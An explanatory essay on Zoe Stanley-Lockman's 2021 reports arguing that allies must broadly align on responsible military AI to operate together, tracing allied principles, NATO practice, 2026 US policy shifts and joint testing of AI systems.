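# Zoe Stanley-Lockman on responsible military AI as a condition for allies to operate together

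## Why differing AI ethics could stop allies from operating together

Zoe Stanley-Lockman's central argument about artificial intelligence (AI) is that allied armed forces can use it together only if their governments agree, at least roughly, on how to build, test and use it responsibly. Her 2021 reports describe her as an analyst of military innovation, emerging technologies and defence cooperation, writing on her own behalf. Her profile at the Peace Research Institute Oslo lists her as an associate research fellow at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore. Before that she was an associate analyst at the European Union Institute for Security Studies (EUISS), where, according to its author page, she worked on the defence industry, arms exports and military capabilities. Her other writing from these years includes a 2020 EUISS chapter on transatlantic technology cooperation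 and a 2021 article in the *Journal of Strategic Studies* on how the American military services pursue innovation.

Stanley-Lockman makes this argument in two reports written to advise the US Department of Defense. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University in Washington, published both in August 2021. In *Responsible and Ethical Military AI*, she compared public documents on AI ethics in defence from the United States and six of its allies, and asked where the differences might cause trouble. The companion report, *Military AI Cooperation Toolbox*, catalogues existing agreements, staff exchanges and institutions through which the department could work on AI with other countries.

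She also contributed to *NATO-Mation*, a paper on AI strategy that Gilli, Gilli and colleagues (2020) wrote for the NATO Defense College in Rome. No part of it can safely be attributed to her. The byline reads "by Andrea Gilli, with" three others, lists her last, and does not credit anyone with individual chapters. In her footnotes the following year, she cites the paper under Andrea Gilli's name alone.

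### Interoperability and responsible AI

Interoperability is the ability of different countries' forces to understand each other and operate together. Stanley-Lockman gives this definition alongside a more formal one from RAND, an American research organisation: forces are interoperable when they can provide services to each other, accept services in return, and use them to operate effectively together. NATO doctrine recognises three dimensions of interoperability: technical (hardware and systems), procedural (doctrine and procedures) and human (language, terminology and training). A radio that cannot receive an ally's signal is a technical failure. Two units with compatible radios can still fail procedurally if one unit's orders forbid it to act on the other's request.

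Responsible AI means designing, testing and using AI so that it stays lawful, reliable and under accountable human direction. Stanley-Lockman asks whether defence institutions adopt AI in ways that respect the moral reasoning behind the use of force, comply with the law and limit unintended consequences. All the allied documents she compares commit to applying existing law to AI and keeping humans responsible for decisions. The second commitment extends to design, where engineers should fit the machine to the person using it rather than expect the person to adapt their judgement to the machine.

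So the allies start from common ground, but each ranks and interprets these ideas in its own way. Stanley-Lockman worries about how these differences would affect a coalition, a group of countries conducting a military operation together, whether or not a treaty binds them.

### How ethical disagreement could divide a coalition

Stanley-Lockman gives most of her reasoning in one paragraph of her introduction. She makes several causal claims there, which rest on different evidence, and one could be wrong even if the others are right.

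One obstacle is that allies may permit different uses of the same AI. Governments apply their ethical and legal views when they authorise particular equipment and set rules of engagement, the orders on when and how their forces may use force. For example, one government might require an analyst to check every identification that image-recognition software makes, while its ally lets officers act after spot checks. Officers from the two countries could then look at the same screen in the same headquarters, but only some of them would be cleared to act on it. Stanley-Lockman cites General Denis Mercier, who as Supreme Allied Commander Transformation led the NATO command responsible for modernising the alliance's forces. In March 2018 he told NATO's senior civilian and military bodies that legal, ethical and political differences between allies could "endanger our capacity to operate together".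 He also said that the level of confidence in new technologies would affect their adoption. Mercier was warning about the future, and Stanley-Lockman cites no operation in which the problem had occurred.

Stanley-Lockman also argues that if countries build AI on different legal and doctrinal assumptions, a coalition may field systems that some of its members cannot use. The fullest account of how this would happen is in an article she cites, Joanna van der Merwe's *NATO Leadership on Ethical AI Is Key to Future Interoperability* (CEPA, 2021). Van der Merwe points out that developers need answers to ethical questions while they are still building the system. A government's views on human dignity, human control and accountability affect which data the developers use, how they label it and which outcomes they count as acceptable. Those choices then determine how testers evaluate the system and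 where commanders may deploy it. A cautious ally could restrict an older weapon through the orders for using it, but later orders do not remove the part of the disagreement that is already in a model's training data.

Her third path concerns casualties. If technologically advanced allies send AI-enabled support and fewer troops, others may conclude that they are avoiding their share of the risk to life. Suppose two countries, Norland and Estmark, agree to protect a mountain road from insurgents. Norland sends forty technicians and a system that searches drone video for buried bombs, and most of its analysts work from Norland. Estmark sends 900 infantry. After six months Estmark has lost eleven soldiers and Norland none. Norland's ministers can reply that their system found sixty bombs and saved many Estmark lives, and that any government should keep its own people out of danger where it can.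 That may not satisfy Estmark's parliament after eleven deaths. If its members also believe, as some French officers do, that a soldier's right to kill depends partly on accepting danger in return, Norland's contribution will look dishonourable as well as inadequate. The next time Norland asks for troops, Estmark sends fewer or attaches conditions.

For this path, Stanley-Lockman cites *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, 2020), a RAND study that included a wargame. The study found that autonomous and unmanned systems could affect America's ability to assure its allies of its commitment. That fits the example, because troops in harm's way are stronger evidence that a country intends to stay than a video-analysis system is.

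She states the casualty argument in two ways, with the blame on opposite parties. In her discussion of France, suspicion falls on the advanced ally that sends software. In her introduction, it falls on countries with higher ethical thresholds, whose scruples limit what they develop and contribute. Both could happen, but resentment over unequal burdens can also arise without any ethical disagreement, so shared principles would not prevent all of it. In *Allies and Artificial Intelligence*, Lin-Greenberg (2020) recalls the 1999 air war over Kosovo, when many NATO members had few precision-guided munitions or lacked the training to use them, so a small number of allies ended up carrying out the campaign. Lin-Greenberg expects AI to produce similar "haves" and "have-nots", with the haves complaining that the others do too little.

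All of these failures would also do political harm. Forces that cannot communicate and work together suffer tactically, and Stanley-Lockman adds that their governments may come to trust each other less. That loss of trust could then make these problems worse, because allies already struggle to exchange the sensitive military data that AI needs, and they will share less of it with a partner they have begun to doubt. She also notes that political leaders have to trust the information they receive, because disputes over whether it is sound can slow a decision or weaken the alliance's cohesion.

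### Why she leaves autonomous weapons out

Most public argument about military AI concerns autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human deciding each time. Stanley-Lockman studies other military AI instead, including mission-support software, some command-and-control systems, tools that detect cyber intrusions, intelligence systems, and the administrative AI that any large organisation might buy. Many of these are decision-support systems, which analyse information or propose options while a human decides.

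Stanley-Lockman separates the ethics of military AI from the debate over autonomous weapons for a conceptual reason and a practical one. AI and autonomy overlap, but a system can raise ethical problems without acting on its own or killing anybody, as when an intelligence tool performs badly on unfamiliar data. The practical reason is that diplomats had already been discussing lethal autonomous weapons since 2013 under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Foreign ministries often led for their governments there, whereas defence ministries have more say over the software she is interested in. The United States had also kept the subjects apart since a 2012 directive on autonomy in weapons, which made a comparison with its separate AI principles easier.

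Experience inside NATO supports her choice. Steven Hill's *AI's Impact on Multilateral Military Cooperation* (2020) draws on his time as the alliance's legal adviser, a post he held until February of that year. The less dramatic applications drew attention at NATO, and he concentrates on two: intelligence and surveillance, and cyber defence. He writes that this was more likely because current and foreseeable technology pointed to more prosaic uses than because allies were reluctant to duplicate the UN talks.

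By excluding lethal autonomous weapons, Stanley-Lockman leaves out the systems over which public disagreement between allies is best documented. Lin-Greenberg cites a survey in which 74 per cent of South Koreans and 72 per cent of Germans opposed these weapons, against 52 per cent of Americans, and suggests that either government might object to an ally using AI-enabled lethal weapons on its territory. Stanley-Lockman's report has no comparable evidence of voters or parliaments objecting to an ally's cyber-detection software. The distinction between autonomous weapons and other military AI is also hard to maintain. She concedes that many countries treat the two subjects together, and that the systems she studies could become components of autonomous ones. Her point about rules of engagement applies most strongly to software that helps choose targets, which is among the kinds of decision support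 closest to weapons.

### Whether failure to align must undermine joint work

Stanley-Lockman writes that differences "could" and "may" cause these problems, but she ends the paragraph with a much firmer claim. If the allies do not align their views on the ethics of military AI, she writes, this "will inevitably undermine" how well their forces can cooperate and understand one another. Her sources do not support so strong a claim. Mercier gave a warning, van der Merwe made a forecast, and the RAND finding is about what could happen. In the footnote to that sentence, she quotes Yll Bajraktari, executive director of the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. Bajraktari thought that if allies joined a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons and the United States did not, the split would "likely hinder" interoperability. This claim, too, is less than certain, and it concerns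 weapons that Stanley-Lockman has excluded.

Past operations also suggest that differing AI ethics would not inevitably stop allies from operating together. The United States never joined the 1997 convention banning anti-personnel mines, while most of its NATO allies did, yet they fought together for years in Afghanistan. Many contingents there also operated under national restrictions on where they could go and what they could do.

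Hill explains that NATO manages such differences through a tradition of "legal interoperability". He quotes Peter Olson, who says NATO handles legal questions "pragmatically rather than doctrinally". The alliance expects each participating state to act lawfully under the rules that apply to that state, and does not require all members to adhere to a single body of law. In practice, a commander who knows that one contingent is not allowed to do a job can give it to another.

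AI makes the jobs harder to separate, because a mine stays with the army that lays it while an intelligence system's output goes to everyone. Hill describes NATO combining data from its own and its members' sensors, in volumes too large for traditional human analysis, and using AI to look for patterns. If one ally's software sorts the data, its developers' assumptions about what counts as suspicious affect the intelligence that every contingent uses, including contingents whose own law would have required different assumptions. Each state must still follow its own law, but it now depends on choices it did not make and perhaps cannot inspect. This inference, drawn from Hill and van der Merwe together, seems the best reason to think that the old pragmatism might not work for AI.

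AI could also strain alliances by leaving leaders less time to decide. NATO decides by consensus, and Hill warns that allies might see AI-driven speed as a way to bypass the political control of the North Atlantic Council, its governing body. Lin-Greenberg similarly argues that leaders in any alliance with less time have less room for the bargaining that alliances depend on, and that they may also lack confidence in a system that cannot explain its output.

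Allies' positions on AI ethics are also harder to compare than their positions on mines, where anyone can look up which countries have joined the mine convention. Hill observes that national AI strategies use many of the same terms, but that it is unclear whether governments would agree on how to apply them to a specific military use. Two allies might both promise "human control" and discover during an operation that they meant different things by it.

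Hill writes that uncertainty about the rules may reduce trust, which might hamper cooperation, but he does not call this inevitable. His remedy is dialogue. As a precedent, he cites the consensus NATO members reached, after much legal discussion, on sharing battlefield evidence to prosecute foreign terrorist fighters. He also expects benefits, since AI could help bring all the allies up to speed on a fast-moving situation. The Strategist's *Ukraine shows AI changing how coalitions fight* likewise suggests that AI could improve interoperability. GLOBSEC US Foundation's *AI and Allied Defence*, which covers NATO and the European Union, treats "unmanaged decoupling" as the greatest risk and competing approaches in themselves as a lesser one.

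That milder version is easier to defend than Stanley-Lockman's own wording. Commanders can plan around a difference that a government has declared in advance, although some contingents can then do fewer jobs and others must do more. The greater difficulty is a difference that nobody has noticed, because it lies in a training set or in a phrase that allies share but interpret differently. NATO's members evidently took some form of the danger seriously. According to NATO's summary of its AI strategy, they endorsed common principles for military AI in October 2021 with the stated aim of coherence "to enable interoperability".

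### Whether ethics should come before research

General André Lanata, Mercier's successor at Allied Command Transformation, accepted that ethics mattered but disagreed about the timing. In his foreword to *NATO-Mation*, by Gilli and colleagues, he called for "informed trust" in machines and for decision processes that comply with legal obligations and ethical principles. But he expected the ethical issues to emerge as the work went on, and he told political leaders that ethical reflection is "essential but must not slow us down" in exploring the technology and in research and development. His reason was that commercial companies drive AI at a pace traditional defence procurement has never had to match, so armed forces that move slowly may find a tool obsolete before they can use it.

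Stanley-Lockman argues that many allies see a firm approach to ethical risk as something to settle before they invest in AI capabilities, including defensive ones. If she is right, postponing the ethical questions saves no time, because these allies will not invest until they are settled. She names no ministry that held back funds for this reason, so the claim rests on her reading of allied policy. A case that Lin-Greenberg describes lends it some support. Google employees protested against their company's part in Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used machine learning to analyse drone video, and Google ended its involvement. The objectors were engineers, not an allied government, but the project did lose one of its developers over an unsettled ethical question.

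The two positions are partly compatible, since Lanata was defending exploration and research, while Stanley-Lockman was writing about investment in capabilities that forces would actually field. A laboratory can test an idea well before a minister decides whether to buy it. Lanata's position is harder to reconcile with van der Merwe's argument that governments can no longer leave ethical questions to the later stages of development and procurement. By the time a prototype works, its developers have already chosen and labelled the data, and in doing so have answered some of those questions. Stanley-Lockman also warns that the ethics-first approach can go wrong if ministries announce principles they don't intend to implement ("ethics washing"), or if a country treats ethics as its sole contribution, a cheap way to "do" AI.

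## How far the allies' positions agree

When Stanley-Lockman compared the allies in 2021, she found much more agreement about military AI than disagreement. She set six of them (France, Australia, the United Kingdom, Canada, Germany and the Netherlands) beside the United States, which was then the only country to have adopted ethical principles for AI in defence. The Defense Innovation Board, an independent committee advising the Pentagon, had spent fifteen months preparing those principles. It consulted the public, ran a tabletop exercise and involved officials from close partner countries. In February 2020 the Department of Defense adopted five principles, largely as the board had recommended:

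- Responsible: staff use appropriate judgement and care, and remain responsible for how they develop, deploy and use AI.
- Equitable: the department takes deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias.
- Traceable: the relevant staff understand the technology and can audit its methods, data sources and documentation.
- Reliable: each system has explicit, well-defined uses, and the department tests it within those uses throughout its life.
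- Governable: people can detect unintended consequences, and can switch off a system that behaves in ways nobody intended.

Stanley-Lockman assessed the allies against this list, using what their ministries, research agencies and companies had made public. She sorted them into three groups by how much she found. An ally whose ministry had well-developed but secret guidance would therefore rank low.

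| Ally | Her category | Main document | Standing of the document | Compared with the US principles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | Articulated | Military AI strategy (2019) | Ministry strategy, alongside advisory ethics opinions | Adds "controlled" AI; treats bias only as part of reliability |
| Australia | Articulated | *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* (2020) | Technical report, not government policy | Adds law as a separate heading, and contestability |
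| United Kingdom | Emerging | Defence laboratory's introductory guide to AI (2020) | Guidance that nobody had to follow | Also asks whether to pursue a capability at all |
| Canada | Emerging | Military Ethics Assessment Framework (2017) | Research framework for human enhancement | Adds effects on society; has no equivalent of "governable" |
| Netherlands | Nascent | Research institute's study of AI and national security (2020) | Technical report | Lists risks, including dependence on foreign companies |
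| Germany | Nascent | White paper on a future combat aircraft system | Written by Airbus and a Fraunhofer research institute | Borrows a civilian EU checklist |

The allies shared a commitment to existing law and human responsibility. They also agreed that developers should look for ethical risks at the design stage and use technical measures to limit them for as long as the system is in use. Some of the remaining differences were only in wording. Several allies, but not the United States, made "trust" a principle, and the Australian report matched its trust heading to the American principle "reliable".

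The evidence for this agreement is weaker than it looks in a table. The Australian report came from a single workshop. Canada's framework was about enhancing soldiers' bodies and minds, but Stanley-Lockman used it because its designers meant it to suit any emerging technology. The German paper came from industry, since Germany's foreign ministry led on the subject and concentrated on arms control. Japan and South Korea are missing because they had published nothing she could compare. She warns against reading a gap in the comparison as a disagreement. By the same reasoning, similar wording in an advisory report and a binding policy is weak evidence that the two governments would act alike.

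Later work supports her general point. *Charting the way forward*, a review of allied principles by the Canadian peace research organisation Project Ploughshares, finds growing acceptance that the technology should be reliable and that human judgement should have an appropriate role. It also finds that no specific blueprint for responsible AI in defence has emerged, and that some government experts want much faster adoption than others.

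### Three differences that could obstruct joint work

The French strategy calls for "controlled" AI (*maîtrisée*, meaning mastered or harnessed), which Stanley-Lockman warns readers not to confuse with human control over weapons. For the French ministry, control includes being able to audit an algorithm, its configuration and the data behind it, especially in critical applications such as weapons. The motive is partly geopolitical. The strategy says France must not be "dependent on technologies over which it has no control" and complains of a Chinese and American "stranglehold" on AI.

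Suppose French and American companies build a targeting aid around an American model. French officials ask which data trained the model and who can alter it. The American supplier refuses to answer, because someone else owns the data or because the supplier has no legal authority to send it abroad. The software may work well, but France cannot call it controlled. France can then make an exception, pay for a second system or leave the project. An exception is quite possible, because the same French guidelines treat interoperability with allies as a priority.

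Australia's distinctive idea was contestability, which its defence report recommended borrowing from the government's civilian AI principles. Under those principles, people should have a timely way to challenge an AI system's use or output when it significantly affects them. Stanley-Lockman's examples are administrative, such as software that recommends officers for promotion. If Australia and the United States used such a tool to fill posts in a combined headquarters, an Australian officer who was passed over might demand a review. The reviewers would need records that the American side may regard as confidential, and the two governments would have to decide whether to keep using the tool in the meantime. Stanley-Lockman advises Washington to find out beforehand whether joint activities with Australia could face formal challenges. Washington could not have found this out in 2021, because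 Australia's defence department had not adopted the idea and the threshold of "significant" impact was vague.

The last difference she flagged is in civilian rules. A government directive on automated decisions requires Canada's defence department to assess the impact of its algorithms. Some EU countries apply the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, to their armed forces even though it exempts defence. A joint logistics or personnel system could therefore wait months for a Canadian assessment that no American office requires, and a European ministry might refuse to hand over soldiers' records to train the system. Canada's defence department had already run into trouble at home for inadequately protecting privacy in a project that used AI to improve workplace diversity.

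Stanley-Lockman cites no joint project that any of these differences stopped. If partners learn early about an appeals procedure or a privacy assessment, they can probably write it into the agreement and allow time for it. Sovereignty is harder to settle, because the supplier and its government may have good reasons to keep the control that the ally wants.

### What has changed outside the United States

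Governments have written much more about responsible military AI since 2021. *Principles of Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence and Applicable International Law* (2025), from HCSS, a security think tank in The Hague, describes a proliferation of national and multilateral principles. Britain had only an introductory guide in 2021 and now has a formal defence publication on AI, JSP 936.

As the allies have published more documents, they have also worded the same promise in more ways. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, compares several versions. American policy on autonomous weapons calls for appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force. JSP 936 calls for "appropriate human oversight", and a related British document uses the phrase "meaningful human control", achieved through human involvement suited to the context. An officer could reasonably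 think these mean the same thing, but they could also differ in practice, since somebody can oversee a process without making each judgement in it.

Public trust in AI also varies. The National Interest's *Shared Responsibility* cites survey data showing high trust in India and Turkey and low trust in Japan and among traditional NATO allies. These data concern AI generally, so they are weak evidence of attitudes toward any particular military system. Still, they suggest that if a coalition's software made a serious mistake, the Japanese or German government might have more to explain to its public than the Turkish government would.

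### Whether the United States still leads

Stanley-Lockman assumed that the Pentagon was ahead and that allies would develop their views partly in response to it. The Pentagon policy chief, Sasha Baker, likewise called the United States "a global leader in responsible military use of AI and autonomy" in remarks published by the 315th Airlift Wing, a US Air Force Reserve unit. She was promoting a political declaration on military AI that the US government had asked other states to join.

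The tone in Washington is now very different. In January 2026 the Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now also calls itself, issued an AI strategy signed by Secretary Pete Hegseth. Under a heading about replacing "utopian idealism" with "hard-nosed realism", Hegseth defines responsible AI mainly as AI without ideological "tuning" or supplier usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. He tells the department that moving too slowly is a bigger danger than "imperfect alignment". He also creates a board that can waive any requirement not set by statute.

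Defense One (2026) reads the strategy as treating responsible AI and ethical considerations as "blockers" to be eliminated. That goes a little beyond the text, because Hegseth's list of blockers includes testing and certification but not ethics. He neither mentions nor rescinds the five principles, but he orders officials to bring all existing AI guidance into line with his memorandum.

The principles still have some legal and administrative support. The Department of Defense's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons requires AI in those weapons to be consistent with them. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* describes a new assessment framework that must cover compliance with the department's ethical AI principles. Neither protection is complete, because President Trump ordered a revision of the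 weapons directive within 90 days in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, and Congress asked for compliance with the principles without fixing their wording. The U.S. Senate's *HALO Act* (2026), an autonomous weapons bill, would define the principles as they stood on 1 January 2025, which would stop the department from satisfying the bill with a weaker version.

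The June memorandum also keeps a fair amount of their substance. It requires AI to be reliable and controllable, demands testing, and holds commanders accountable. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, sees it as a turn towards caution after the administration's earlier hostility to regulation. However, the memorandum has nothing as specific as the 2020 promise of auditable data sources, the part a French auditor would most want. It calls for interoperability only between American agencies, and mentions allies only as partners with whom Washington may share intelligence about threatening foreign AI.

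The United States has largely stopped organising other countries around responsible AI, though it has not renounced it. This became obvious in February 2026 at the third REAIM summit on responsible military AI, in A Coruña, Spain. The United States had endorsed the texts of the first two summits but did not endorse the third summit's. Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)* had reported beforehand that the country would not actively drive the discussions. Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026), a Reuters story, reported that only 35 of the 85 countries present signed at first, compared with around 60 at each earlier summit. The text's 20 non-binding principles were familiar ones, including human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command, risk assessment and robust testing.

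More countries joined afterwards. The S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore (RSIS, 2026) counted 40 endorsements later that month, and the list in the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) has 45. It includes all six allies from Stanley-Lockman's comparison, as well as Japan and South Korea, but not the United States, which she used as the yardstick. The list is better evidence of the allies' agreement than she had in 2021, because governments endorsed this text, while many of the documents she used came from researchers.

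Eight of NATO's 32 members are missing from Spain's list, including the United States, Poland and the three Baltic states. Delegates told Reuters that tension between Washington and Europe had made some countries hesitate. Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised on the summit process, said that some were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies. These reasons may or may not apply to the absent allies.

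A government could refuse the text without rejecting human control. In November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed that humans should be involved in military AI decisions (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Washington, Beijing and the European allies can all use similar words on that broad point. Horowitz and Kahn, in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*, argue that middle powers should carry on without waiting for the United States, partly because middle powers started the summits. That could preserve a common position among most allies, but the United States, the largest contributor to many coalitions, would have no part in writing it.

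### The Anthropic dispute and control of American models

In early 2026 the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models, over who may limit what the military does with AI. During contract talks in February, Klare writes, Anthropic insisted that the department not use Claude to run autonomous weapons or conduct mass surveillance of Americans. Hegseth replied that only the Pentagon could set such rules. On 27 February, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's technology immediately. Hegseth then told his department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk and bar contractors, suppliers and partners from working with it. A federal appeals court upheld the designation in September. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation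 Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority accepted the government's view that Anthropic's influence over its own models was a security risk. In August a court in California had found a parallel designation to be unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech.

Allies have reason to care about the result of the quarrel between the government and its supplier. Hegseth's strategy requires the Pentagon's AI contracts to permit "any lawful use", which for the Pentagon means lawful for the United States. An ally with stricter rules could once have hoped that a supplier's terms would keep American and allied uses of the same model fairly similar, but it now has to negotiate that with Washington. The Australian report took nearly the opposite approach, treating legal compliance as a minimum that AI should help armed forces exceed. The privacy safeguards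 in dispute concerned Americans. Trump's June memorandum likewise protects the privacy of "American citizens", which would not reassure a European ministry deciding whether to share data about its country's citizens.

The dispute also makes the French position look less unusual. Trump's memorandum requires that no company or adversary be able to disable an AI system on which American forces depend, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. In 2021 Stanley-Lockman noted that the Pentagon was only beginning to connect responsible AI with its supply chain, while France had done so from the start. The US government now demands much the same control over its suppliers that France wanted, but the memorandum secures that control only for the United States. An ally running the same American model gets no veto over changes to it. If that ally had built a shared planning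 tool on Claude, the February order would have required the American users to stop using it at once, whatever the ally thought of the dispute. In practice, Klare reports, many agencies kept using Claude in some capacity.

Access to the most capable models is a related worry. Anthropic and the administration at first tried to restrict access to Claude Mythos, a model that was unusually good at finding flaws in software. Under an executive order of June 2026, developers can voluntarily submit their most advanced models to the US government for review before public release. American officials may therefore see a powerful model, and the weaknesses it exposes, before their allies do. Washington could exploit this dependence, but Klare mentions no allied force that was refused access. He adds that other companies, some of them Chinese, soon offered similar capabilities or were expected to.

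Chinese models are a poor alternative to American ones for an ally that wants to fight alongside Americans, because the 2026 defence act bars the Pentagon from using Chinese AI without a case-by-case waiver. The French strategy proposed closer European cooperation instead, and the case for it has grown stronger. Horowitz and Kahn think some NATO members may be wondering whether to rely on an unpredictable United States or pursue their security more independently. A European model that European officials could audit would answer the French objection, but American forces would then have to decide whether to trust a system they did not control.

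## Joint testing, data sharing and standards as ways to build trust

An ally has more reason to trust a system it does not control if its own engineers have tested it. Stanley-Lockman builds much of *Military AI Cooperation Toolbox*, the more practical of her two reports, on that idea. She proposes no new treaties. The Pentagon already had dozens of arrangements with friendly countries in 2021, and she argues that it could turn them to AI without long negotiations. She sorts them into three groups:

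- Science and technology agreements let governments use each other's test ranges, do research together and buy from each other's industries.
- The US military's overseas network consists of research offices in countries such as Britain, Japan and Chile, along with exchanges of officers, engineers and scientists.
- The multilateral bodies are NATO, the Five Eyes intelligence partnership (Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States) and the AI Partnership for Defense, a looser forum of 16 countries that the Pentagon set up in 2020.

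The overseas offices were good at finding foreign research but often failed to pass it on. They kept no common database, and a researcher with something to share might not know whom to tell. The Five Eyes had made the most practical progress. At an exercise in Australia in 2018, their engineers tested jointly written software meant to let one person control 17 different unmanned systems. Few other groups of countries trust each other enough to quickly follow their example.

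### How one country tests on another's range

Stanley-Lockman calls testing, evaluation, validation and verification (TEVV) an important but underrepresented part of military AI cooperation. TEVV checks that a system meets its specification and works for its intended use. In 2021, the United States had test and evaluation agreements with eleven countries: Australia, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Another agreement covered the Five Eyes as a group.

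Two governments first sign a general memorandum. When one wants to use a particular range, they add an arrangement for that project, which can cover several rounds of tests over several years. The visiting country pays for the tests it runs but not for building the range. Either country can also post soldiers or civilian staff to the other's facilities, and the agreement gives both countries a legal basis for exchanging test data. Before Congress created the programme in 2001, foreign partners generally obtained American test services through foreign military sales, the system through which Washington sells weapons.

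Other experts wanted the allies to build joint test sites for AI. Stanley-Lockman accepts that such sites might be technically better, because designers could include the latest methods and simulated environments from the start. But governments would have to coordinate their plans and commit money before testing began. Under the existing agreements, they could start testing sooner and find out in the process how much data their partners were willing to share.

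Stanley-Lockman's best evidence that testing foreign products leads to cooperation is an older Pentagon programme that tests products from allies. Over 40 years, 280 of its projects led to purchases. Most of that period was before modern machine learning, so the record supports joint testing in general more than joint testing of AI.

There are slightly more testing agreements now than in 2021. DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational testing office, reported in its review of fiscal year 2023 that a transatlantic agreement with France, Germany, Italy and the United Kingdom, which Stanley-Lockman had listed as under negotiation, was in place. A year later DOT&E counted 12 bilateral agreements, and 17 projects from earlier years were still running. These totals cover every kind of equipment, so they are weak evidence that allies are testing each other's AI.

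### Why a system can pass at home and fail abroad

A learned system derives its rules from patterns in its training examples, including patterns unrelated to its task. If most of the army trucks in the training photographs stand on bare earth, the software may be relying partly on the earth to recognise them, and a test on similar photographs will not expose the mistake. Stanley-Lockman therefore warns that a test validates such a system only for the context in which the test takes place. She notes that the Royal Australian Air Force tested its search-and-rescue software on an orange life raft both in a river and in a sea with whitecaps, to see whether its performance would carry over.

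A system that keeps learning after certification is no longer exactly the system that passed. An enemy can also subtly alter the software's inputs or corrupt its training data before testers receive the system.

Stanley-Lockman argues that testing abroad builds trust between allies as well as between people and machines. If software behaves predictably on an unfamiliar range, its operators have more reason to rely on it, and the host country learns that the software can do more than pass American tests. A bad result should lower everyone's confidence in the software, but it may raise allies' trust in a government that reports it promptly.

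An example with made-up numbers can show what such a test would settle for Norland and Estmark, the invented countries that shared the mountain road. Norland has trained an image classifier to flag military vehicles in drone pictures. On Norland's home range in summer, the classifier flags 95 per cent of military vehicles and wrongly flags 2 per cent of civilian ones. On Estmark's range in snow, it flags 82 per cent of military vehicles and 11 per cent of civilian ones. The engineers also try a stricter setting, at which the classifier needs a higher confidence score to flag a vehicle. In snow, it then flags 60 per cent of military vehicles and 3 per cent of civilian ones.

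The table applies these rates to a patrol on which a drone photographs 10,000 vehicles, 200 of them military.

| Invented figures | Norland, summer | Estmark, snow | Estmark, snow, stricter setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military vehicles flagged (of 200) | 190 | 164 | 120 |
| Military vehicles missed | 10 | 36 | 80 |
| Civilian vehicles flagged (of 9,800) | 196 | 1,078 | 294 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 49% | 13% | 29% |

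Even in summer, about half the flags are wrong because civilian vehicles are so much more common. In snow, about seven in eight are wrong. Both governments could still use the classifier to choose which pictures an analyst looks at first, since checking 1,242 flags is less work than checking 10,000 vehicles, but they should not let officers treat a road without flags as clear.

Estmark and Norland may find it harder to agree on the classifier's setting. Estmark's infantry would run into the vehicles that the classifier missed, so Estmark prefers the more sensitive setting. Norland lets its officers act on flags after spot checks, so its lawyers prefer the stricter setting, which flags far fewer civilians. The two governments could compromise by using the sensitive setting and having an analyst confirm every flag. The test doesn't settle how many mistakes to tolerate, but its figures let them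 argue about that before the operation.

Major General Paul Lynch, NATO's deputy assistant secretary general for intelligence, raised a similar worry in a hypothetical case reported by Breaking Defense (2026). Two allies each train a model on their own images, with their own labels, and send a NATO commander contradictory reports. Lynch asked which report the commander should use, and "with what confidence". If both countries had tested their models on the same images beforehand, the commander would have at least some basis for choosing between the reports.

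### Turning shared principles into common procedures

Test results are hard to compare if countries record different things about their systems. NATO's usual remedy is a standardisation agreement, in which members agree to apply a common technical or procedural standard. Existing agreements cover areas such as image formats, data storage and the links that carry data between systems. Stanley-Lockman suggests adding standards for how armed forces document AI and decide where they may use it.

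The principle that AI should be reliable does not by itself specify what testers should measure. A standard could require developers to record the lighting in which they collected their training images. It could also set how robust a system must be for a given type of operation, which civilian standards do not cover. Approval could depend on the surroundings, so that forces might use a decision-support system in open country but not in a city, or only when nobody is within a certain distance. Under such an agreement, Estmark would receive Norland's classifier with a record showing that it had never been trained on images of snow.

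Stanley-Lockman concedes that allies find it easier to agree on a standard than to apply it at home. AI standards were also not ready in 2021, so she recommended that partners begin with benchmarks, audit trails and shared advice on certification.

Even with common documents, allies' systems could still reach different decisions. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *One more challenge to EU unity?*, a paper from the European army cooperation body Finabel, points out that current frameworks cover connections and data protection but not whether systems reach decisions in compatible ways. Developers often build military decision-support systems around fixed rules that people can understand. Two armies could exchange data perfectly and still get different advice if their developers chose different rules.

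Broad agreement on good testing practice may be the easiest step. CNAS's *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024) describes a white paper on the subject that American, Indian, European and Chinese experts completed after nearly two years of unofficial talks. If experts from rival powers can write such a document together, allies should be able to as well, but sharing real systems' test results with each other requires much more trust.

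### Secrecy, money and the gap in the Indo-Pacific

Stanley-Lockman expects some partners to withhold test data because anyone who reads a detailed test report can learn how to make the system fail. CSIS's *Benchmarking as a Path to International AI Governance* adds that states may hide poor results to protect their reputations. Sometimes a government cannot share the data even if it wants to, because most American defence contracts leave the rights with the contractor.

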